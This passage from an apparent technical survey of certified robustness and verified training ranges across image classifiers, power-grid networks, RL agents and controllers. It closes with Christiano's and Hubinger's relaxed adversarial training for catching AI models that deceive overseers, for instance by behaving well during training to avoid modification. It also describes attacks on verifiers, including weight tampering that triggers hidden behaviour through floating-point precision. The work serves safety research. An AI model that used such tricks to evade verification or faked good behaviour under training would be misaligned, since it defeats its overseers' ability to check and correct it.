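On ImageNet with these settings, the faster test approved 56.11% of images, while full smoothing certified 70.06%. The faster test needed one pass per image for the certificate instead of 1,950, and both methods used another 50 passes to choose the label. But the 5% limit applies to all inputs together, so almost 9% of the approved inputs could be false approvals. These could also all fall in one class. If that class made up a tenth of the inputs, half its images could be falsely approved without breaking the guarantee.

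### Changes outside the region

A proof at radius 2/255 does not cover an image in which even one colour value has changed by 3/255. The network may still classify such an image correctly, but the proof does not show whether it will. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes this point as part of a general warning that an attacker who measures changes differently from the verifier can produce inputs outside the certified region.

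Rotation is a more practical example. When a rotation moves a sharp edge by one pixel, some pixels can change from black to white, which is more than 100 times the permitted change of 2/255. The rotated image is then far outside the usual perturbation region, even though a person may hardly notice the rotation. The region does include images with static that no camera would produce.

A verifier can sometimes handle rotation if the region is defined by a limit on the angle instead of on the pixel changes. Mangal and colleagues describe methods that do this and certify every rotation up to that limit. This is a separate guarantee, and it does not cover changes in lighting or rotations combined with other alterations. They also argue that nobody can formally specify the full set of images that look alike to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks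 at once.

### Verifying an input when it arrives

A deployed system receives images without labels, and an attacker may already have altered them. One response is to certify each image on arrival and refuse to answer if certification fails. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds this refusal into the classifier, using limits on how fast each score can change. If Kᵢ is the limit for class i, the classifier predicts class j only when

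$$f_j(x) > f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon \quad \text{for every other class } i.$$

The system abstains unless the verifier proves that the prediction is constant within distance ε of the received image. If an attacker produced that image by changing a clean image by at most ε, the clean image lies within this region and must have the same prediction, so the attack did not change the answer.

Certified accuracy on unaltered images does not measure how often this check will succeed. In the worked network with margin z = h₁ − h₂ + 3.5, the region around (0, 0) has a smallest margin of 1.5, so a complete verifier certifies it. An attacker can move the input to (0, −1), where the margin is still 1.5 and the prediction is correct. But the region around that point includes (1, −2), where the margin is −0.5, so the verifier cannot certify the received input. An attacker who cannot cause a wrong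 answer may still be able to make the system useless by causing such failures. The original input would have to be robust at twice the radius to prevent them.

Slow verification is a further obstacle. The AD-CERT network's test images took an average of 26 seconds each to verify, and some took far longer. Certificates based on limits on how fast scores can change take milliseconds, because software computes the limits once in advance. Mangal and colleagues therefore consider this approach best suited to checking inputs as they arrive, though it requires networks designed to have tight limits. SortNet is also fast, because it proves robustness with one ordinary pass.

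Certification on arrival also doesn't show that the answer is right. A classifier that calls every image a cat is perfectly robust, and a verifier will certify all its predictions. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' results, full smoothing certified 70.06% of ImageNet images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong. The share for AD-CERT is unknown because its designers never ran the verifier on misclassified images.

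Attackers can deliberately produce certificates for wrong labels. The Shadow Attack, from *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), makes large but visually subtle pixel changes to an image so that the network mislabels it and gives the wrong label a strong certificate. The certificate is valid because images near the altered one receive the same wrong label, but the original image lies outside the certified region.

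Mangal and colleagues prove that a certified input "is not an adversarial example", assuming that the attacker's change is no larger than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is safe under that assumption, but they doubt that a real system's operator can know how much an attacker has changed an input. So they conclude that a certificate cannot distinguish a clean input from an attacked one.

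### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each operation. Rounding inside the verifier can make a bound look better than it is, and rounding inside the network can produce a prediction that the exact calculation would not. Either error can invalidate a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a search for images on which rounding makes a complete verifier's result wrong.

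*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how much rounding matters for a certifier that bounds how fast the margin can change. The certifier made no rounding errors, so any failure had to come from the network's arithmetic. The paper found false certificates for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances, an attack on every certified test image found no failures. The networks' rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the check comfortably.

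The result changed when Murray tampered with the MNIST network's weights, adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to subtract it again. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes fine detail that the subtraction can't restore. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently, making those certificates false. With the same tampering on CIFAR-10, Murray found 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

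Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that tampering can go further and make a network behave differently on different computers. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. A unit that computes this sum can detect the precision and switch on hidden behaviour. One such MNIST network had an accuracy of 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Other networks detected the order in which the computer added numbers, which can depend on the hardware and on how many images it processes at once.

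Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds. All eight missed the behaviour triggered by precision and the hardest of the three versions triggered by the order of addition. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verified network would still differ from the one in use. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations and having the verifier follow it exactly.

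Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the region and also requires the margin to exceed that amount. It rejected every false certificate he had found and few valid ones, except on CIFAR-10, where it rejected more valid certificates but extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them. His method covers fully connected networks and changes measured by Euclidean length, so it does not apply directly to AD-CERT's convolutional network.

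Nobody has reported tampering with AD-CERT's network, and Murray's results on ordinary networks suggest that rounding would invalidate few, if any, of its 6,508 proofs. A buyer who receives a network and its certificates from an untrusted supplier has much less reason for confidence.

### Whether partial guarantees are useful

Mangal and colleagues defend certification because it ends the contest between attackers and defenders within the certified region. They consider resistance to tiny pixel changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a network that fails on changes nobody can see is hard to trust with larger ones. They also cite work on vision-based control systems in which more accurate perception allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole system.

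Cullen and colleagues worry that people may misinterpret the word "guaranteed". An operator who believes that a certified network is secure may drop other protections, leaving it exposed to rotated images or perturbations larger than the certified radius. They add that certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows which distances are not worth searching, and recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. They acknowledge that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think that false confidence is likely to outweigh it. They support this mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies use as advertising, and offer no study of how people use certified classifiers.

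For an operator who mainly faces ordinary images and known attacks, the teacher is a better choice than the AD-CERT network. It classifies 88.67% of unaltered images correctly, against 79.21%, and is four points more accurate under AutoAttack. A new attack would have to lower the teacher's accuracy by more than another 7.3 points, to below 65.08%, before the proofs alone showed that the AD-CERT network was more robust. A drop of that size seems unlikely for a well-trained teacher, since AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by only three points, but nothing rules it out. AD-CERT's proofs are worth the lost accuracy when an undiscovered attack would do great harm and the attacker is limited to small pixel changes.

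## Training against violations of other formal rules

All the proofs so far concern one kind of rule, that a label must not change when an image changes slightly. Engineers have other rules for neural networks, such as keeping a power grid's voltages within limits or returning a drone to a hover. Attacks and bounds work for these rules too, but the rule determines what a proof covers and how hard it is to obtain.

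*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines a property as an input set X and an output set Y. A network f satisfies the property if f(x) is in Y for every x in X, and a specification is a list of such properties. A satisfaction function s measures how well an output meets the condition, with s(f(x)) ≥ 0 exactly when f(x) is in Y. For a robust classifier, X is the perturbation region around one image and s can be the smallest margin. A counterexample is an input in X whose output is not in Y.

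### Searching for counterexamples and retraining

Counterexample-guided training repeats these steps:

1. The optimiser minimises the ordinary training loss, subject to the rule holding at every counterexample found so far.
2. A complete verifier searches all of X for the input with the lowest value of s.
3. If that value is at least zero, the loop stops. Otherwise the input joins the list of counterexamples and the loop starts again.

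If the loop stops because the verifier finds no more violations, it ends with a proof. But many implementations replace the verifier with an attack such as PGD and stop when the attack fails to find a violation, which doesn't prove that none exist. Adversarial training usually stops after a fixed number of passes through the data, even if the attack still succeeds.

With a complete verifier, the loop may never stop. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one parameter θ, which starts at 0. The output is θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and it must not be negative, so the correct answer is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample finds x = 1, and the next training step solves the problem. A verifier that returns any counterexample might instead return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Training raises θ only enough to fix each counterexample, so θ never gets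 past 1/2.

| Model and rule | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear rule, bounded input set with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or linear classifier, linear rule, box of inputs | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded input set | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded input set | No |
| Any model, with a verifier that returns any counterexample | No |

The loop ends for the simple models because a worst counterexample always lies at one of the input set's finitely many corners. For a neural network, it can lie anywhere in the set and can move after each round of training.

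When Boetius and colleagues repaired image classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the weaker verifier, which stops at the first counterexample, usually made repair faster overall, even though it often took more rounds. Starting with an attack and calling the verifier only when the attack failed could save much more time, because the attack ran about ten times as fast.

### Losses from logical formulas and losses from bounds

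Writing a separate loss for every rule is tedious and easy to get wrong. Differentiable logics, which Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, compare in a common framework, translate a logical formula into a loss automatically. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, use these main rules:

$$L(a \le b) = \max(a-b,\,0), \quad L(\varphi \wedge \psi) = L(\varphi) + L(\psi), \quad L(\varphi \vee \psi) = L(\varphi)\,L(\psi).$$

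"And" becomes a sum because both parts must be zero, and "or" becomes a product because one zero is enough. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that DL2 has no separate rule for "if A then B" and instead rewrites it as "not A, or B".

One of Fischer and colleagues' rules for CIFAR-100 requires the total probability of the classes that show people to be either very small or very large. This discourages a network from splitting probability between classes such as boy and bicycle. If the limits are 0.1 and 0.9 and the network gives the people classes a total probability of 0.3, the loss is the product of the distances from the two limits, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

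DL2's loss at an input is zero if and only if the formula holds at that input, so a zero loss does not guarantee that the formula holds elsewhere. To train over a region, DL2 uses PGD to search for an input that satisfies the negation of the rule, then lowers the rule's loss there. The one-input network used earlier to explain catastrophic overfitting shows how this search differs from a bound. Suppose the rule is that the network's margin must be at least 0 for every x from −1 to 1. DL2's loss is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, but 1 at x = 0.5, where the network breaks the rule. If the search misses that point, training stops improving the network.

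If the loss uses IBP's lower bound for the whole region, which is −3, in place of the margin, it becomes 3. This overstates the violation, but the loss can't be 0 if any point in the region violates the rule. Once training raises the bound to at least 0, the loss is 0, which proves that the rule holds throughout the region.

### One change applied to many images

An attacker who paints a pattern on a camera lens cannot adapt it to each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single change δ that the attacker applies to every input, and the training problem becomes

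$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big].$$

The maximum is now outside the average, which makes the attacker weaker. Suppose brightening a patch makes the network misclassify image A, and darkening it does the same for image B. An attacker who can change each image differently causes both errors, but one who must apply the same change to both images causes only one. A perturbation region around a single image cannot express this rule, because the rule concerns how the same change affects several images.

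Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, reasoned that training should focus on changes that harm at least two images. Their method, CITRUS, runs an attack on each image in a batch to find a damaging change. It then adds each change to all the other images, draws a small box around each result as SABR does, and sums the IBP losses. A batch of five images gives 20 boxes, and computation grows with the square of the batch size. The small boxes cover only part of the harmful changes, so a low loss does not prove that the network is robust.

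An incomplete verifier checked the networks on groups of five images. For each group, it computed a lower bound on how many images would still be classified correctly under the worst single perturbation applied to all five. The average of these bounds over all groups is a lower bound on accuracy for the whole test set under a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each group is at least as strong. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy against universal perturbations.

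| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 59.41% | 48.94% / 39.05% | 25.92% / 18.50% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 65.38% | 52.38% / 41.57% | 28.85% / 21.53% |
| TAPS | 79.76% / 66.62% | 52.82% / 40.90% | 28.98% / 24.71% |
| CITRUS | 83.45% / 66.98% | 63.12% / 39.88% | 35.62% / 26.27% |

At 8/255, CITRUS gains more than ten points of clean accuracy and loses less than two points of certified accuracy. The gain comes from leaving out each image's own adversarial perturbation. When Xu and Singh added the boxes for those perturbations back, clean accuracy fell to 50.24% and certified accuracy barely changed, at 40.06%. Adversarial training against universal perturbations kept clean accuracy as high as 94.91%, but certified accuracy was at most 1.51%.

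CITRUS's lead on Tiny ImageNet is less convincing, because Kaulen and colleagues later found a better-tuned SABR network that beats it on both measures. The SABR network's certificates also hold even against an attacker who adapts to each image. Tuning helped much less at 8/255, so CITRUS's gain in clean accuracy there is stronger evidence for the method. Xu and Singh warn that certificates against universal perturbations could give false confidence where an attacker can adapt.

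### Limits in a power grid

Grid operators repeatedly solve AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand while keeping voltages, line currents and generator outputs within limits. Exact solvers are slow, so Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to imitate one. The input set contains every combination of loads with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. This is the network's whole intended operating range, so a proof over it would cover every normal input.

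Their main network predicts the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators or loads connect. Currents and powers then follow from fixed formulas, through which CROWN can carry bounds. (A network that predicts generator settings needs an iterative solver to recover the other quantities, and bounds can't pass through that solver.) The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \Lambda \sum_{c} \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{n=1}^{N_c} \bar\nu_{c,n},$$

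where ν̄ is an upper bound on how far component n can exceed limit c for any permitted loads, N_c is the number of components with that limit, and Λ is a weight.

The formulas contain operations that CROWN's fast passes do not handle directly. The size of a voltage with components a and b is √(a² + b²), which the training program replaces with the larger component plus 0.414 times the smaller. For components of 3 and 4 this gives 5.24 instead of 5, and it never underestimates the size. The program bounds products of voltage and current with linear upper and lower limits, which are tighter when the ranges of the two factors are narrow. Training therefore penalises voltages and currents from the 50th pass through the data, but penalises generator outputs only after the 300th, when those ranges have shrunk.

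After training, α,β-CROWN ran a binary search for the smallest upper bound on the violation that it could prove. The table gives these bounds for training without and with the bound penalty, as multiples of the grid's reference value for each quantity.

| Grid | Voltage | Line flow | Generator active power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 68.89 → 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 70.98 → 2.32 |
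| 300 buses | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 171.85 → 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 3,820 → 4.66 |

The bound of zero proves that no permitted loads make the 57-bus network predict an overloaded line. The other figures are upper limits on the size of a violation and don't show that one occurs. Much of the improvement probably comes from tighter bounds, not safer predictions. On 5,000 test cases for the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation was 0.01 without the penalty and 0.05 with it, so a true worst case near 53 seems unlikely. Giraud and colleagues attribute the largest generator figures partly to the verifier's time limits.

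On the largest grid, the penalty lengthened training from 19.9 to 28.3 hours. The network also matched the demand at individual loads less closely, and for active power the match fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. Giraud and colleagues accept that a voltage ceiling of 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use. The generator ceilings matter less, because an operator can clip the settings to their limits.

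### Bounds on an agent's choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A deep Q-network estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. An attacker who slightly alters the agent's observation can make a bad action look best. But a rule that forbids every change of action would be too strict, because switching between two almost equally good actions does no harm.

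Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, built this into a method called RADIAL. It mixes the ordinary loss with a penalty computed from IBP's limits on the values. If a is the action taken and y an alternative, the penalty for y is

$$D \cdot \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + 0.5\,D\big), \qquad D = \max\big(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big).$$

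If the chosen action is worth 10 with a lower limit of 7, and the alternative is worth 6 with an upper limit of 8, then D is 4 and the penalty is 4 × (8 − 7 + 2) = 12. If the alternative were worth 9.9 with an upper limit of 11.9, the intervals would overlap far more, but the penalty would be only about 0.5.

On the Atari game RoadRunner, an ordinary agent's average score fell from 43,390 to 0 under PGD at radius 1/255. The RADIAL agent scored 44,495 without an attack and 44,445 under the same attack. At 5/255, five times its training radius, it still scored 23,820, against 3,350 for an earlier robust method. On unseen levels of the game Fruitbot, an attack at 5/255 reduced an ordinary agent's score from 26.1 to 8.5, while RADIAL's stayed close to 26.1. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, however, ordinary agents scored higher than RADIAL agents except under the strongest attack.

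These scores do not guarantee worst-case performance, because the attack only tries to change the agent's action, without checking that the new action is worse, and it sometimes raised the score. Guaranteeing a minimum score would require checking every sequence of actions the attacker could cause, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore proposed a greedy test that, at each step, takes the lowest-valued action that the bounds allow. The test is fast, but it can overestimate the worst-case reward, because an action that looks acceptable now may lead to worse states later. They declined to call RADIAL a "certified defense", because training on bounds provides no certificates for unseen data.

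Resistance to small pixel changes also does not carry over to other changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary agents withstand changes in brightness, contrast and rotation better than RADIAL agents. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes training for agents that use randomised smoothing. Smoothing gives certificates, but the paper notes that the reward they guarantee tends to fall rapidly to zero as the perturbation radius grows.

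### Full proofs for control systems

A controller for a physical system can sometimes get a guarantee about the whole future from a rule about single moments. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, study systems that move partly by a predictable drift and partly by random noise. The controller must bring the system to a goal before it enters an unsafe set. Their networks learn a certificate, a function V of the state that satisfies four conditions:

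- V is never negative;
- V is at most 1 at every starting state;
- V is at least β at every unsafe state;
- everywhere else outside the goal, V falls on average.

The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. The average of V starts at 1 or less and cannot rise. If the system became unsafe with probability above 1/β, those cases alone would raise the average above 1.

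A one-dimensional example shows how bounds check the last condition. Let the state follow dx = −x dt + x dw, where dw is random noise, and take V(x) = x². For a system with drift f and noise g, the average rate of change of V is

$$f(x)\,V'(x) + \tfrac12\, g(x)^2\, V''(x) = -2x^2 + x^2 = -x^2,$$

which is negative except at 0. If the system starts between −1 and 1 and is unsafe beyond ±4.47, then β is 20 and the probability of success is at least 95%.

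For states from 1 to 2, interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, by −2 and 4. Their sum gives an upper limit of 2, which is positive and so doesn't prove that V falls. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives upper limits of 0.25 for the lower half and −0.5 for the upper half. Splitting the lower half again gives −0.44 and −0.88. All three cells now have negative upper limits, which completes the proof for this range.

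Kong and colleagues' loss adds up the positive parts of such limits for all four conditions over cells that cover the entire state space. Training adjusts V, and optionally the controller, while the program keeps splitting the cells with the worst violations. Once the loss reaches zero, every condition holds everywhere, so the certificate is valid without separate verification. As a partial converse, they proved that if a network meets the conditions strictly, its loss approaches zero as the cells shrink.

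The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. For one family of systems, always with a guaranteed success probability of 95%, they report:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Training a controller and certificate together also worked for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, in about 23 hours. For ten variables, using a million random sample states in place of cells took about 94 seconds. The result shows, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the state space. It does not guarantee the lower limit on the probability of success, which applies only if the conditions hold everywhere.

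In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) handled noise-free systems with up to eight variables. Their certificate is a Lyapunov function, whose value must fall at every step until the system settles at its target. The training loss combines linear bounds on each cell with the worst input PGD finds there. By the end of training, between 94.0% and 99.9993% of the cells passed, and α,β-CROWN then split the rest until every system had a complete proof. Training also needs a term that enlarges the region where the rule applies, because it could otherwise satisfy the rule by shrinking that region to almost nothing.

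Proofs for a planar drone with six state variables took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier counterexample-guided method, and covered a region 16 times as large. For an eight-variable version, they took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9 and covered a region 164 times as large. Shi and colleagues attribute these gains to training on the quantity that the verifier computes. Reusing the training cells also mattered, because verification of the larger system ran past 12 hours when they weren't reused. The two methods also enlarged the region in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds.

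### Why image classifiers stop at partial proofs

A low IBP loss can prove that an image classifier is robust around its training images, but the guarantee is needed for new images. These lie elsewhere, and no one can specify the set of all cat photographs for a verifier to search. A controller's states, by contrast, form a box with known limits. Training can cover the same box that the final proof must cover, so the guarantee does not depend on generalizing from training data to future inputs.

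The number of inputs matters as well. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 cells for five variables and 256 for eight, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. Verifiers for images therefore split ReLUs instead, of which there are thousands. The power-flow networks lie in between. They have two inputs for each load, which makes 84 for the 57-bus grid and 1,006 for the 793-bus grid. Their operating range is well defined, but they have too many inputs to divide it finely, and most of their proofs only bound the size of a violation.

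Training also has more freedom in control problems than in image classification. Any function that meets the conditions can serve as a certificate, so training can find one whose bounds are tight. An image classifier has to match fixed labels, and tightening its bounds usually lowers its accuracy.

The control proofs assume that the equations of motion, including the noise level, are correct. If a drone carries a load that its equations leave out, the proof does not cover its flight.

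## Relaxed adversaries for behaviour that has no formal definition

A computer can check a positive margin or a voltage limit, but no one has written a comparable rule for whether an AI system is deceiving its users or helping to cause a disaster. People may still recognise such behaviour, so an adversary could search for situations that cause it, with a judge in place of a formula. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that ideas from verification could strengthen this search. The adversary would submit relaxed attacks, which are easier to find than real ones, and the judge would assess those. Evan Hubinger later put a version of the idea into mathematical form. Neither reported testing it on an AI model.

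### Searching for catastrophes with a judge

Christiano had already described the underlying problem in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). An agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of its observations and actions. An oracle decides whether a transcript is catastrophic, meaning that it records behaviour so bad that it must not happen even once. For a weak system, the oracle can be a human analyst. The harmful actions of a powerful system might look harmless to a person, so its oracle would have to be a team of people and AI systems more capable than the agent. The oracle can judge imagined transcripts, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world, but there is no time to consult the oracle during real episodes.

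With unlimited access to the oracle, training could remove every catastrophe. Before each episode, the program would run the agent in all possible environments, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until it found no more. But the number of environments grows exponentially with the number of observations. Even 100 yes-or-no observations have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, which is more than 10³⁰.

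Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a second agent, which acts as the environment and is rewarded when the transcript is catastrophic. If this adversary fails a set number of times in a row, the real episode begins. As with image classifiers, an unsuccessful search does not prove that no failures exist. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then reach the 24th failure, and a thousand times as much computation would add only ten more. The outside world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it would eventually trigger failures that the search had missed.

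He aimed to rule out only what he called malign failures, in which a system remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. A system that becomes confused in a new situation can also do harm, but he thought ruling out every such error was neither necessary nor possible.

### Christiano's argument

The argument for relaxed attacks has five steps:

1. A powerful model must avoid catastrophic behaviour on every input it will meet, and an adversary that finds no failure does not establish this.
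2. A verifier proves safety by ruling out attacks in a larger set, which contains all the real attacks and others that nobody could carry out.
3. A well-chosen larger set makes the adversary's search much easier, and makes the proof that no attack exists much shorter.
4. An overseer that can recognise catastrophic behaviour in concrete cases could be extended to judge attacks in the larger set.
5. Developers could therefore train a model against the larger set of attacks even if nobody can write down a specification.

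Certified training of image classifiers already relies on a larger set that is easier to search. IBP, for example, quickly finds the worst point in a box that contains every reachable hidden state. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which Christiano named as an example of verification, aimed to end the arms race between attackers and defenders with defences that withstand every attack in a given class. It could define failure as a wrong label. The new and uncertain step is the fourth, in which an overseer must judge attacks that may not correspond to any real situation.

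### The primal and dual views

Christiano explained the larger set of attacks through duality, which pairs an optimisation problem with a second problem whose solutions bound the first. The adversary's problem, the primal, is to find the input on which the system behaves worst. A solution to the dual is a certificate that no input produces behaviour worse than some bound. The simplest certificate is a list of every input with a demonstration that the system behaves well on it. This list is exponentially long, which matches the exponential difficulty of the search.

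A small example shows how a certificate can be shorter. Suppose that a system reads n switches, each set to +1 or −1, and that its danger score D is the number of pairs of switches in opposite positions. With 20 switches, we want to prove that D never exceeds 100. The full list has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. But D can also be written as

$$D = \frac{n^2 - (x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_n)^2}{4}.$$

A square is never negative, so D is at most n²/4. For 20 switches, this gives a bound of 100 without checking each of the more than one million cases.

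This proof uses very little information about the switches, which keeps it short but also allows attacks that no setting of the switches can produce. With three switches, the limit is 9/4 = 2.25, but the true maximum is 2 because at least two of the switches must agree. An adversary can reach 2.25 by submitting −1/2 as the average of each product x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ instead of submitting a setting. No random choice of settings has these averages, because the three products add up to −1 or 3 in every setting, so their averages can't add up to −1.5.

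Such a set of averages is a pseudodistribution. A real probability distribution over settings gives every squared expression a non-negative average. The submitted averages meet this condition for squares of weighted sums of the switches, although no distribution produces them. Standard methods can find the worst pseudodistribution of this kind in polynomial time, while finding the worst real input can take exponential time.

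The extra attacks matter if the danger threshold is close to the true maximum. If the system failed at an average score of 2.1, the pseudodistribution would count as a successful attack, even though every real setting is safe. A longer proof can exclude this attack. Squaring 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ shows that the three products always add up to at least −1, which lowers the limit on D to 2. A stronger proof system leaves the adversary with fewer impossible attacks, but finding attacks takes more computation.

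Other kinds of proof give the adversary other freedoms. Proofs in first-order logic allow an attack in any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, though this matters only when there are infinitely many cases. Some linear programming proofs allow an attack on an extension of the network to states the network never reaches. Wong and Kolter enclose a network's hidden states in a convex set. They explain that, as a result, their method detects every adversarial example among new images but may also flag harmless inputs.

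In a later comment, Christiano suggested running a model on relaxed inputs, such as intervals or "putative moments of a distribution over inputs". Moments, like those in the switch example, are averages of the inputs and of their products. Training would require the model to behave acceptably on relaxed inputs as well as real ones. Christiano said he had no simple, non-technical description of the idea.

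### An overseer in place of a specification

Even a fast verifier needs a specification to check. Christiano considered two ways to get one before turning to relaxed attacks. Developers could use a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification, because they would not have to run it after deployment. Verification would then transfer the slow model's reliability to a faster one. They could also work in stages, using each trusted system to help build a stronger overseer for the next. This would still require a trusted starting point, perhaps limited to a narrow range of questions. He thought none of his approaches was satisfactory alone.

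His third approach relaxes both the model and a checker that recognises catastrophes in concrete cases. Suppose a model f chooses an action and a second network g gives the action a safety score, with negative scores for catastrophic actions. IBP can carry a box of inputs through f and the resulting box through g. If the lower bound on the score is positive, no input in the box leads to an action that g scores as catastrophic. This is a valid proof about g's scores, but whether the actions are safe depends on how well g recognises catastrophes.

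A human judge cannot process a box of inputs in this way. Developers would have to train a system to judge relaxed attacks, presumably starting with cases that people can assess. Failure to find a successful relaxed attack would then be evidence only to the extent that the system's judgement could be trusted on new attacks. Christiano acknowledged that the dual solution would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and would no longer be a traditional certificate. He did not say what the overseer should conclude from a set of averages that no situation could produce.

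### Pseudo-inputs as predicates

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger developed a version in which the adversary describes a situation in words. He adopted Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, which must meet two conditions. Developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behaviour doesn't make a hard task much harder. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing of interest is acceptable, but deceiving the overseer might not be.

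Rewarding acceptable behaviour on the training data guarantees it only on average, and that guarantee can fail when conditions change. Hubinger was especially worried that a model might learn a different objective from the one used to train it, and might behave well during training to avoid being modified. A search for specific inputs that cause bad behaviour could miss such a model, because nobody can construct a future situation in full detail.

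The adversary may therefore submit a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains X". Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs:

- a model can learn, without too much difficulty, never to behave unacceptably on any of them;
- the adversary can easily find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist.

The requirements conflict. An adversary can easily submit "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", but this description assumes the failure that the adversary is supposed to find, and every model would fail on it. In Christiano's version, the rules would have to exclude such descriptions.

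Hubinger replaced this exclusion with probabilities. He treated a pseudo-input as a predicate α, a condition that is true of some inputs and false of others. Let C(M, x) mean that model M behaves unacceptably on input x. An overseer estimates how likely α is to hold in deployment, and how likely M is to behave unacceptably when it does. The penalty added to the training loss is

$$L_M = P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\,\big|\,\alpha(x)\big),$$

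where x is an input from deployment and P stands for the overseer's estimates. The adversary tries to find the α that makes this product as large as possible.

The product is the chance that α holds and the model misbehaves. With correct estimates, it never exceeds the model's total chance of misbehaving, and it equals that total if α covers every failure. Suppose a model fails in ten unrelated situations, each of which has a 0.1% chance of occurring, and no two occur at once. A predicate that describes one of them gives a penalty of 0.1%, while a predicate that covers all ten gives 1%. Hubinger had written that the two quantities agree only if some permitted predicate matches the failures exactly, but a reader pointed out that a predicate that is true of every input also works.

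That predicate leaves all the difficulty to the overseer, who must estimate the model's overall chance of failure without any hint from the adversary. Hubinger saw two reasons to keep the adversary. It breaks the estimate into smaller parts, and developers can train it separately by rewarding it for finding predicates that the overseer considers dangerous.

The overseer and the adversary are each the model with additional help, which Christiano calls amplification. In the simplest version, a person consults the model to answer the questions. For instance, the person would ask for a situation in which the model is particularly likely to recommend an unacceptable action.

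### The factors of RSA-2048

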